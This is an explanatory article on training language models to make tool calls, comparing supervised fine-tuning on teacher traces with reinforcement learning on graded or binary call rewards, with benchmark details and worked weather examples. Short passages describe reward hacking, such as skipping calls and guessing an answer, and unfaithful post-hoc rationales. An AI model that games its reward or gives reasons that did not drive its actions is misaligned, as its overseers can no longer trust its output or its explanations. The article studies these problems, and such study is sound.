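# Training language models to call tools: imitating a teacher's reasoning or rewarding correct calls

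## Tool calls, the reasoning before them, and two ways to train both

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot look up today's weather, query a company's database or book a flight on its own, so developers connect it to ordinary programs called tools. To use a tool, the model writes a *function call* (or tool call), a structured output that names the tool and gives its arguments. Software outside the model reads the call, runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from.

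Tool-using models usually write a *rationale* before the call, in which they review the request, choose a tool and work out the arguments. A model can learn to write both the rationale and the call by copying examples from a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and a program grades the calls. Early work relied on copying, according to *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning became a serious alternative in 2025, when *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of training the same models both ways. Copying trains the model on every word of the rationale, while the usual reward for a correct call checks at most that a rationale is present.

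### A request for the weather

Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. The model has one tool, with this description:

```
get_weather: returns the current weather for a place
  location (string, required): "City, State", e.g. "Austin, TX"
  unit (string, required): "fahrenheit" or "celsius",
      whichever is customary at the location
```

The user gave a city and nothing else. The tool also needs a state and a unit, so the model has to supply two things that the request left out. A good rationale might read:

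> The user wants the current weather, which get_weather returns. The location must have the form "City, State". San Francisco is in California, so the value is "San Francisco, CA". The usual unit there is fahrenheit.

The call follows:

```
get_weather(location="San Francisco, CA", unit="fahrenheit")
```

The program runs and returns its result:

```
{"temperature": 61, "conditions": "fog"}
```

From this the model writes its answer to the user, that San Francisco is foggy and 61°F.

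Cheng and colleagues use a version of this request to show how a call goes wrong. After reinforcement learning, a model wrote a rationale that picked the right tool but didn't mention the "City, State" format or the default unit, and its call was incomplete. A person would understand `location="San Francisco"`, but a program that requires a state may reject it or return the weather for a different San Francisco.

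### What each kind of training changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how probable each next token is, given the text so far. Both kinds of training adjust the weights, but they differ in where the training text comes from and in what determines the direction of the adjustment.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on finished examples. For tool use, these are often teacher traces, which are records of a stronger model's rationales and calls on similar requests, along with the tool results. SFT raises the probability of every token the teacher wrote. With the weather request, it makes "CA" more probable after "San Francisco", and it does the same for each word of the teacher's rationale. SFT doesn't check whether the call was right, so if the teacher left out the state, it trains the student just as strongly to leave it out, unless someone has filtered out that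 example.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, called rollouts. The model receives the request and the tool description and produces several complete rollouts. A scoring rule gives each one a number, the reward. Training then makes the tokens in the better-scoring rollouts more probable and those in the worse-scoring ones less so. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the San Francisco request, and three contain the right call while five omit the state. Training makes the three successful attempts more probable in full, including their rationales. Because the scoring rule doesn't grade the rationales, those three become more probable whether or not they helped produce the correct call.

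A reward is *verifiable* when a program can compute it by a fixed rule, without a judgment from a person or a second model. Function calls suit this well because a program can split the call into its parts, check that the name is `get_weather`, and compare both arguments with a reference call stored with the training example. The same output always gets the same score, and scoring takes very little compute. However, the program only checks that the call matches the reference, which may not be the only acceptable call. A strict matcher gives no reward for "San Francisco, California", though a real weather service might well accept it.

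Some verifiable rewards are *call-level rewards*, which score a single function call, as in the check just described. Others are *outcome rewards*, which score the final result of a task, whatever calls led to it. If the user asks whether San Francisco or Sydney is warmer, a call-level reward compares each of the two weather calls with its reference, whereas an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer names the right city. With outcome rewards, developers don't have to write a correct call for every step, which helps in long tasks that can be completed in many ways.

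Both rewards leave something unchecked. Under a call-level reward, the model can earn full reward by making both weather calls correctly, even if its answer ignores the temperatures. Under an outcome reward, it can skip the calls, guess a city, and be right about half the time. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. The term doesn't imply intent, since training reinforces any behavior that scores well.

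### Reading well, being useful, being faithful

People who praise a rationale may mean any of three properties, and they often confuse them. A rationale reads well if a person finds it fluent, relevant and plausible. It is *useful* if it raises the chance of a correct call. It is *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the call.

A rationale can read well and be useful without being faithful. Suppose the model in the weather example was trained almost entirely on American examples, so it writes `unit="fahrenheit"` whatever the location. Before the San Francisco call, it produces the good rationale given above, including the remark about the customary unit. That rationale reads well, and giving it to a weaker model that tends to forget the state should help that model get the call right more often. But it is unfaithful about the unit, because the city played no part in the choice.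 The San Francisco request cannot expose this, since the habit and the stated reason lead to the same call. A request about Sydney, New South Wales, would expose it, because the stated reason would give celsius while the habit would still give fahrenheit.

The same model might instead have written "Unit: fahrenheit, as in nearly every example." This rationale is faithful, and a developer would learn more from it than from the polished version, because it shows the fault before a user in Sydney runs into it. Most readers would still think it a poor rationale, and for the Sydney request it would be worse than no rationale.

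A rationale can also read well without helping the model make the call. For example, "The user wants the current weather in San Francisco, and the weather tool is the right choice for this" is true, but it doesn't help the model choose the state or the unit, which are the only hard parts of the call. The faulty rationale in Cheng and colleagues' example was much like this.

Usefulness is fairly easy to measure. Cheng and colleagues have a separate model complete the call several times with the rationale and several times without it, then compare the success rates. Faithfulness is harder to measure because what determined the call is inside the model, and a reader sees only the text. They also asked eight people to rate rationales on several qualities, including faithfulness. Such ratings show how faithful a rationale looks, which is closer to how well it reads than to how faithful it is.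 A better test is to change something, such as the city in the request or a sentence in the rationale, and check whether the call changes as the rationale implies it should.

Cheng and colleagues say that models trained only on final correctness often write "post-hoc rationalization", text that accompanies a call without guiding it. If they are right, such rationales are poor evidence for diagnosing errors, however good the calls are. A developer choosing between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore has to ask both which gives more accurate function calls and which gives rationales that reflect the basis of those calls. Accurate calls don't answer the second question, because the model that uses fahrenheit out of habit gets the unit right in every American city, even if its rationale gives another reason.

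### What the benchmarks score

Published comparisons of call accuracy lean on three benchmarks, and their scores for function calls take no account of the rationale.

The most widely used benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built it from functions and requests that experts wrote or users contributed. According to *LoopTool* (2025), its third version has 4,951 items, of which 3,951 are single-turn, which contain one request, and 1,000 are multi-turn. Among the single-turn items, a "simple" item offers the model only one tool, such as `get_weather`, while a "multiple" item offers several to choose from. A "parallel" item requires more than one call, such as when a user asks about the weather in both San Francisco and Oakland. A "parallel multiple" item requires several calls and a choice of tools.

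BFCL checks most of these items without running the tool. A parser turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks the call into its name, arguments and values, and a program compares the tree with the reference and with the tool's specification. This lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points out that the method tolerates reordered arguments but is strict about types. A call that puts `unit` before `location` can still pass, while one that gives a number in place of the string "fahrenheit" fails.

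BFCL reports results separately for synthetic ("non-live") and user-contributed ("live") requests. The non-live set is static, and *STAR* (2026) warns that models trained on public data may already have seen it. The live set is meant to reduce that problem, and its requests are messier. BFCL checks multi-turn items differently because several sequences of calls can be acceptable. At the end of each turn, a program compares the state of a simulated system, such as its files or bookings, with the expected state. It also checks that the model's calls include the minimum needed to produce the response.

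The remaining part of BFCL is *irrelevance detection*, where no available tool fits the request and the model should make no call. For example, a user might ask for the slope of a line when the only tool is `get_weather`. The score is the share of these items on which the model makes no call. A model that never called anything would get 100%, so a high score means little without the scores on the other parts. Cheng and colleagues found a model that behaved nearly this way when choosing a separate model to test rationales. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the candidates, succeeded on 98.75% of the irrelevance items but only 0.73% of the items that needed a call.

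The weights of BFCL's parts have changed between versions, shifting toward harder tasks. According to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), web search and memory tasks together make up 40% of the official total in the fourth version, multi-turn tasks 30%, and non-live, live and irrelevance tasks 10% each. In 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on one-shot requests but struggled with long conversations and with deciding when not to act. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on non-live items and still fail the multi-turn ones.

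*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is older and smaller, and it runs its tools. It implements 73 tools and has 314 annotator-written dialogues containing 753 calls. The dialogues fall into three levels. At the lowest level, the model sees the tools' descriptions and only has to call them. At the middle level, it must first find a suitable tool with a search function. At the highest level, it must also plan a chain of calls to meet one complex request. A call counts as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotators' call and returns the same result. This is more forgiving than matching the arguments, because differently worded calls can have the same effect. API-Bank also scores the model's reply to the user by how much its wording overlaps with a reference reply.

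ACEBench puts more emphasis on defective requests. *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark into Normal, Special and Agent items, and *FAMA* (2026) gives its size as 2,000 entries in English and Chinese. Normal items resemble BFCL's single calls and use the same kind of syntax-tree check. Special items contain a flaw that the model must identify: a missing argument, a wrong one, or a task that no available tool can do. For example, "What's the weather?" doesn't name a city, so any call would be an error. In Agent items, the model interacts with a user simulated by another language model, and scoring covers both the end result and the steps taken to reach it.

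Overall scores on these benchmarks should be read with care, because research teams often run only some of the parts. For example, three papers report different overall BFCL scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any tool training. Qian and colleagues report 41.97%, which includes multi-turn tasks, on which the model scored 4.25%. Cheng and colleagues report 66.47%, an average of non-live, live and irrelevance scores, and Zhang and colleagues report 76.95%, an average of only non-live and live. These different selections explain much of the spread. But the model's scores also differ on the non-live requests alone, from 55.50% in Cheng and colleagues' tests to 86.46% in Zhang and colleagues', so the prompt and output format that each team required probably matter as well. Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning are safest within a single paper, where both models are tested with the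 same prompt and scoring script.

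## How a model learns from a teacher's written tool traces

Supervised fine-tuning on tool use needs thousands of worked examples, which people are slow to write. Research teams therefore have language models invent the requests and write the calls, use programs and other models to filter out bad examples, and train a student model on the rest. How a team produces the examples determines whether they contain rationales, and whether those rationales helped produce the calls that follow them.

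### Making the calls

Many later projects, including Zhang and colleagues', train on two datasets from 2024. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind the first, xLAM, which has 60,000 single-turn examples. The team started from ToolBench, a public collection of 16,464 web services, and dropped those with poor documentation or no working connection. After adding 134 Python functions, they had 3,673 tools they could run. For each batch, a program picks one or more tools, a few sample requests with their calls, and a prompt template. A teacher model then writes several new requests and the calls that answer them.

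Each pair has to pass three checks. A program first discards any output it can't parse, and any call that uses a function or argument missing from the tool's description. It then runs the call and discards the pair if the tool returns an error. Finally, another language model reads the request, the call and the result, and judges whether the call and result match the request. This check can catch a call that runs without error but answers only part of the request.

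How much of the data passes filtering depends heavily on the teacher. Liu and colleagues collected 40,000 pairs from each of four models. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the strongest, had 84% of its pairs accepted, while the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-33B had 34%, mostly because its calls wouldn't run. The released set uses only the two best teachers. Three people inspected 600 of its examples and found minor faults in 28. Putting rejected examples back into the training data lowered the students' accuracy, and the smaller student lost more.

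A student that sees only successful calls may learn to call a tool every time. The team therefore made 8,000 more examples by deleting a needed tool or parameter and changing the correct response to an empty call or a short refusal. These examples teach the skill that BFCL tests as irrelevance detection.

The second dataset, from *ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), has far more tools, but its makers did not run them. They had a language model read technical manuals and similar documents, extract things a tool might do, and write descriptions of new tools. The pool holds 26,507 real and invented tools across 390 domains. Three language models then act out conversations as the user, the assistant and the tools. The assistant can make a call or ask for missing information, and the model playing the tool makes up a plausible result. The assistant generates each action several times,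 and the pipeline keeps it only if the attempts agree.

ToolACE's checks also work without running anything. Rules compare each call with the tool's description, and language models check for faults such as argument values that appear nowhere in the conversation. These checks are inexpensive and work for tools that don't exist, but they can't detect when a real service would reject a well-formed call. The public part of the dataset, on Team-ACE's Hugging Face page, has about 11,300 examples.

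More recent pipelines often cover whole tasks. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), for example, the teacher GLM-4.6 wrote 10,000 traces drawn from web text. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that scores a teacher's traces and repairs the weak ones before fine-tuning. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order to avoid requests that no available tool can meet. They first build a chain of tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, such as one that finds a company, one that retrieves its financial statement and one that calculates its growth. They then run the chain on real values, and a language model writes a matching user request, a rationale and a reference answer only if the chain works. Of the chains they ran, 81% worked, which gave them 2,587 traces. Each trace became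 three requests, from explicit to vague, making 7,761 examples.

### Where the rationales come from

xLAM contains no rationales. Liu and colleagues usually asked the teacher to fill in a "thought" field as well, because this raised the share of usable output, but the rows they released hold only the request, the tools and the calls. ToolACE's assistant goes through a structured thinking step when it decides on a call, yet later users of the data have still had to supply rationales of their own. Zhang and colleagues remark that synthetic tool datasets often lack explicit reasoning, so that fine-tuning on them teaches only the call. The dataset that Ouajdi and colleagues built does include a rationale with every example.

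One way to get rationales is to have a teacher answer the requests again. *STAR* gave the requests from xLAM, ToolACE and two other sets to a teacher model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote its reasoning and then its own call. *FunReason* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write rationales for the xLAM requests, and found that its natural reasoning made better training text than rationales GPT-4o wrote by following a prescribed strategy. A rationale written before the call can influence it, although a habit like the one with fahrenheit may still determine the call.

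The other way is to start with the call and write the rationale afterwards. Ouajdi and colleagues do this deliberately and call the results "post-hoc rationales". *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) also does this, for models that use tools to answer questions about images. GPT-5 produces the traces, and a second model then rewrites the thoughts to make the reasoning more varied, leaving the calls, tool results and answers unchanged. The new thoughts can't have produced the calls, because the calls already existed.

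A finished training example doesn't show which way its maker used, because the rationale comes before the call in both. One of the sample rows in *APIGen* shows how misleading this can be. The request is "What is the weather in Palo Alto?", and the call gives the location as "Palo Alto" and the units as "Celsius". The user didn't ask for Celsius, the tool doesn't require a unit, and Palo Alto is in California. Suppose that a second model now has to write a rationale for this call. It might produce this:

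> The user wants the current weather in Palo Alto. No unit was given, so I will use Celsius, the international standard.

That rationale seems sensible and leads to the call, but the teacher may have chosen Celsius only because the tool's description lists it before Fahrenheit. If the call had contained "Fahrenheit", the second model could have written an equally plausible sentence about American custom. Its rationale would fit whichever call it received, so a reader can't learn from it why the teacher chose Celsius.

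The Celsius rationale would pass ordinary quality checks. Hao and colleagues have QwQ-32B check that a rationale starts from a proper premise, that each step follows from the one before, and that the last step points to the reference call. The Celsius rationale arguably meets all three conditions. A later stage of the same pipeline can also correct the call after the rationale has passed, so the rationale and the call can be less closely connected than they look.

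Rationales written after the call can also be bad teaching material, because the writer already has the answer and can skip the step that was hard to work out. For example, a writer given a call that contains 4471 can easily write "The company's identifier is 4471." A student given only the request cannot work out that number, so it learns to state identifiers confidently without any basis.

### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

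Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one example, the usual SFT loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the request with its tool descriptions, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens the teacher wrote, and *p* is the probability the student gives each one. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.105 to the sum, and one with a probability of 5% adds 3.0. The loss reaches zero only if the student gives every token a probability of 100%. ToolACE also uses this formula before training to judge how hard an example is for a particular student and to adjust the difficulty of new requests.

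Every token has the same weight in the average loss, whether it belongs to the rationale or the call. The student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, never from its own, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

Suppose a teacher's trace for the San Francisco request has 178 tokens of rationale and 30 tokens of call. Because every token is weighted equally, the rationale supplies 178 of the 208 terms in the loss, or about 86%. Suppose also that the student gives 90% probability to every token in the trace except the state, where it gives 5% to "CA" and most of the rest to "GA". When the student writes its own call, it will usually get this one character wrong and request the weather in San Francisco, Georgia.

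The student's loss is 0.119. If it also gave "CA" a probability of 90%, its loss would be 0.105, so the error that ruins the call adds 0.014 to the loss. The student could lower its loss by the same amount without fixing the state, by raising the probability of each rationale token from 90% to about 91.5%. Training still pushes it toward "CA", because that token contributes by far the largest term to the loss. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that the call fails without "CA", while writing "since" where the teacher wrote "because" does no harm.

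### Giving the call more weight

In the data that Hao and colleagues prepared, the imbalance is greater than in this illustration. Their rationales average 351 tokens and their calls 31, so about 92% of the tokens belong to rationales. They split the loss into two averages, one for each part, and choose the weights themselves:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rationale}} + \beta L_{\text{call}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

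Ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to setting α, the rationale's weight, to the rationale's share of the tokens. With 178 rationale tokens and 30 call tokens, setting both weights to one half would make each call token count about six times as much as each rationale token.

The team tried a range of values for α, the weight on the rationale, and measured accuracy on BFCL's live requests. Accuracy rose as α increased from 0.1, then fell at higher values. The ordinary weighting of more than 0.9 was higher than the best value.

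The full FunReason method adds another round of training. The student writes its own rationales and calls for the xLAM requests, QwQ-32B checks and corrects them, and the student trains on the ones that pass. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 83.66% on BFCL's single-turn requests after the full method, against 81.94% after ordinary SFT on the same refined data. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 74.63% and 72.97%. Because the full method includes both the reweighting and the extra round, the reweighting may account for only part of these gains of about 1.7 points. Cleaning the data helped the larger model more, raising its score under ordinary SFT from 78.70% to 81.94%.

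Models trained with FunReason and with ordinary SFT scored similarly on BFCL, but the FunReason model kept much more of its programming ability. Before any tool training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 86.6% of the problems on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. It solved 47.0% after ordinary SFT and 84.1% after training with FunReason.

Ouajdi and colleagues went further and left the rationale out of the loss altogether. The teacher's rationale is still in the student's context when it predicts the call, but the student isn't trained to write similar text. They compared this "masked" training with ordinary training on the full trace, using two sizes of Qwen3.5 that could already reason before acting. The table gives the share of test tasks on which each model produced a final answer.

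| Model | Before fine-tuning | Rationale in the loss | Rationale left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41.0% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.5% | 17.5% | 86.0% |

With the rationales in the loss, both models finished fewer tasks than before training. Nearly all of the 9B model's calls ran, so failed calls don't explain its drop. It averaged 6.7 calls per task with a limit of eight turns, and seems to have kept calling tools when it should have answered. A task counts as finished if the model gives any final answer, right or wrong. All the models' answers had little overlap with the reference answers, but masked training also scored higher on that overlap at both model sizes.

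The team suggests that the rationales did damage because a model wrote them after the call. That is plausible, but the team didn't test rationales written before the call, and the experiment was small, with 1,000 training examples and 200 test tasks. Qwen3.5 also already had its own way of reasoning, which almost any unfamiliar style might have disrupted.

*STAR* suggests that training on rationales written before the calls is at least less harmful than training on calls alone. It fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B once on the original calls alone and once on a teacher's rationales and calls. With rationales, the model scored 47.59% on BFCL and 28.7% on ACEBench's Normal items. With calls alone, it scored 44.58% and only 2.1%, the latter because it had overfitted to the calls' format. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 47.33% and 27.2%, so including rationales did little more than prevent these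 declines. The teacher also wrote new calls, so the rationales may not account for the whole difference.

### Pseudo-reasoning

Critics of SFT also raise a more basic problem that better weights wouldn't fix. Zhang and colleagues argue that copying a stronger model's rationales often yields "pseudo reasoning", where the student learns the text's surface patterns but not the decision-making behind them. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with a student trained on the long traces of a deep-thinking model. When offered a tool that doesn't suit the request, the student writes "but wait", as its teacher would, but overinterprets the tool and fails to reject it.

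The SFT loss helps explain this kind of failure. In a reasoning model's traces, "but wait" often comes just before the model catches an error. A student learns the phrase quickly because its wording never changes, but the errors vary and the student lacks the ability to spot them. It can still get most of the tokens right by learning when a teacher tends to sound doubtful.

But the published evidence for the charge is thin. Zhang and colleagues support it with a citation to earlier work, and Qian and colleagues give a single example, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often. An empty "but wait" also doesn't prove that the rest of a rationale is useless. In the weighting experiment by Hao and colleagues, accuracy was lower when the rationale had very little weight, which suggests that learning to write rationales helped the students, even though the rationales may not have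 been faithful.

The best argument for teacher traces is that a weak model may succeed too rarely to learn from its own attempts. Suppose a request requires the model to find a company, retrieve its statement and calculate its growth. A model that gets each step right one time in ten will complete the chain about once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning samples eight attempts per request and rewards only complete success, more than 99% of requests will produce no success. One teacher trace shows the whole chain, including how the second tool needs an identifier that only the first can supply.

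The same holds for syntax. *ToolACE* reports that the 0.5- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 could barely produce a structured call before fine-tuning. Newer models need less fine-tuning. *STAR* warns that reinforcement learning is unstable when applied directly to small models, but in the paper's own tests it improved Qwen3-0.6B on both benchmarks without prior fine-tuning. That model could already write many correct calls, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward.

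Much of what a model learns from traces in this way comes from the calls. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on APIGen's data, which has no rationales, and its score on the 2024 version of BFCL rose from about 40% to 86%. A developer can therefore get a weak model started by training it on a teacher's calls without the teacher's explanations.

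## How a reward for correct function calls is computed and applied

A student model can learn from a teacher's calls without copying them token by token. In reinforcement learning with a call-level reward, a program checks the student's call against the teacher's, which is treated as the correct answer.

Qian et al. and Zhang et al. both train models this way, but with different rewards. Qian et al. use a graded reward, which gives partial credit for a partly correct call, while Zhang et al. use a binary reward, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. *MATCH* (2026) treats this as one of the main ways rewards for tool use differ.

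### Cutting a trace into prompts

Training starts from existing traces. Suppose a user asked whether San Francisco or Sydney is warmer, and a teacher's trace contains a weather call for each city, the two results and the final answer. A script cuts the trace into one prompt per call. The first prompt holds the request and the tool description, and its reference is the San Francisco call. The second prompt adds that call and its result, and its reference is the Sydney call. The script drops any rationale the teacher wrote for the reference call, because the reward doesn't use it.

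Zhang and colleagues turned 800 multi-turn ToolACE conversations into 1,470 prompts in this way. They discarded examples that a program couldn't parse and those whose reference call used a tool missing from the list. Single-turn examples from ToolACE and xLAM brought the total to about 70,000 prompts. Qian and colleagues used only 4,000, and report that adding more of the same kind of data made no noticeable difference. Half of the 4,000 came from ToolACE, a quarter from xLAM, and the rest from Hammer, a dataset in which tool and argument names are randomized, so the model has to read the descriptions.

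Zhang and colleagues keep the calls and their results from the earlier steps of a trace. Qian and colleagues' prompt also has a place for the thought from each earlier round, so the model can still receive a rationale as context. But neither team trains the model to reproduce anything in the prompt.

The trace already contains the tool results, so no tool has to run during training. This makes ToolACE usable, since many of its tools don't exist. However, the model always continues from the teacher's earlier calls, so it gets no practice at noticing and repairing errors in its own. For example, when it reaches the Sydney prompt, the San Francisco call is already there and correct, even if the model would have left out the state.

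The teacher still decides which call counts as correct. In the APIGen example about Palo Alto, the reference call specifies Celsius without good reason. If that row became a training prompt, a model that sensibly chose Fahrenheit would get zero under the binary reward. Reinforcement learning would push the model toward the teacher's odd choice, much as SFT would, except that the model would not have to imitate the teacher's rationale.

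### Two scoring rules

Both teams tell the model to write its rationale between one pair of tags and its calls between another, so that a program can find and parse the calls. Qian and colleagues add a third pair for replies to the user. Their format reward is 1 if all the sections the reference requires appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise.

Their correctness reward has three parts. Let *G* be the set of reference calls and *P* the set of calls the model made. The program pairs each reference call *G*ⱼ with one of the model's calls, *P*ⱼ, choosing the pairs that give the highest total score. It then computes

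$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

Here *N* stands for the set of tool names in the calls, and keys(·) for the argument names in one call. The first part measures how far the tool names overlap, and the second does the same for the argument names. The third gives one point for each reference argument whose value the model matched exactly. The highest possible sum is

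$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\text{keys}(G_j)|$$

The program rescales the sum to run from −3 to 3 and adds the format reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The total therefore lies between −3 and 4. For the San Francisco request, the reference is one call with two arguments, so the highest sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The two argument values make up half of that sum, but with a six-argument tool they would make up three quarters. Choosing the right tool therefore counts for less, relative to filling in the arguments, when the tool takes more arguments.

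Small choices in the matching program can change which behavior the reward encourages. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which reuses this reward, describes a version that compares arguments only between calls to the same tool, so a call to the wrong tool gets no credit even if it shares an argument such as `location`. That version also counts repeated tool names, while the original formula compares sets, which ignore repeats. Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and Oakland, and the model makes both calls correctly but adds a third for Chicago. Under the original formula as written, the extra call doesn't lower the reward. If the program counts repeats, the name overlap falls from 1 to 2/3, and the correctness reward drops from 3 to about 2.7.

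The binary reward that Zhang and colleagues use is much simpler:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is right and the call matches the reference exactly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program converts both calls to dictionaries, which are collections of named values, before comparing them. The arguments can therefore be in any order, but every name and value must match.

The two rewards also give the model different incentives to write a rationale. A correct call with no rationale scores 0 under the binary reward but 3 out of 4 under the graded reward, which is more than the graded reward gives a well-formatted call with one of two arguments wrong.

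*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) uses a variation on the graded reward that weights format at 0.2, the tool name at 0.3 and the arguments at 0.5. The program that computes the reward subtracts credit for arguments that don't belong and rewards the model for making no call when none is appropriate. It also ignores capitalization and treats the text "5" as equal to the number 5, so it accepts some calls that a stricter matcher would reject.

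### From scores to an update

A score of 2.5 doesn't by itself tell the training program whether to make a rollout more or less probable. Both teams decide this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a mathematical model. GRPO compares each rollout with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. If the *n* rollouts in a group have rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the *advantage* of rollout *i* is

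$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The standard deviation in the denominator measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. A rollout's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Qian and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. In that case every advantage is zero, and as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group provides no learning signal.

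The training program then adjusts the weights to increase this objective, averaged over many prompts:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}$$

In this formula, |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout *i*. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the weights being adjusted, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. It starts at 1. Increasing the objective raises the ratio for tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. The "clip" operation limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%.

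The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*, measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This update resembles SFT. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both methods as adjusting the log-probability of tokens, with a coefficient on each one. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from someone else's examples. In GRPO, the model generates the tokens itself, and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative, which lowers the token's log-probability.

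The main settings the two teams used were as follows.

| Setting | Graded reward (Qian) | Binary reward (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 4,000 | about 70,000 |
| Passes over the data | 15 | 7 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| KL penalty (β) | none | 0.001 |

Qian and colleagues dropped the KL penalty to let the model adapt more freely to their format and reward. They found that training converged faster and performance was comparable. Zhang and colleagues kept a small penalty, far below the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. A higher sampling temperature makes the rollouts more varied, so a group is more likely to contain both better and worse calls. Because the two teams differ in all these settings and in their data, comparing their finished models cannot show which reward is better.

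### Four attempts at the weather request

Suppose the model has a web search tool as well as `get_weather`, and makes four attempts at the San Francisco request. All four follow the required format, and their calls are:

```
get_weather(location="San Francisco, CA", unit="fahrenheit")
get_weather(location="San Francisco", unit="fahrenheit")
get_weather(location="San Francisco")
search_web(query="weather today")
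```

The first call is correct. The second has the right tool and argument names but omits the state, so it earns 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 1 for the unit. The program rescales these 3 points out of 4 to 1.5, and the format reward brings the total to 2.5. The third call has the right tool but gives only one of the two arguments, with the wrong value. It earns 1 point for the tool name and 0.5 for the argument names, which gives a total of 0.25 after rescaling and adding the format reward. The web search matches nothing and scores −3, or −2 with the format reward.

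The mean graded reward is 1.19 and the standard deviation is 2.27. Under the binary reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. This gives the following advantages:

| Call | Graded reward | Graded advantage | Binary reward | Binary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.73 |
| State missing | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| State and unit missing | 0.25 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
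| Web search | −2 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.58 |

The graded reward makes the call with the missing state more probable, because that call is better than the group's average, even though a real weather service might reject it. The binary reward makes it less probable, by the same amount as the web search, because it scores both as wrong regardless of which came closer.

However, the graded reward doesn't always encourage the near miss. Suppose the model has improved, and three of its four rollouts are correct while one still omits the state. The rewards are 4, 4, 4 and 2.5, and the near miss now has an advantage of −1.73, the same as under the binary reward. If that rollout had called the web search instead, its advantage under the graded reward would still be −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap whenever a group contains only two different scores. Partial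 credit therefore matters most when the model's attempts fail in different ways, which is more likely early in training.

The choice between binary and graded rewards also matters when none of the rollouts is correct. If two rollouts omit the state, one omits both the state and the unit, and one searches the web, the binary rewards are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The graded reward gives the two calls that omit only the state an advantage of 0.90 each. This moves the model toward the right tool and argument names, but also makes it more likely to omit the state again. The two teams' own experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

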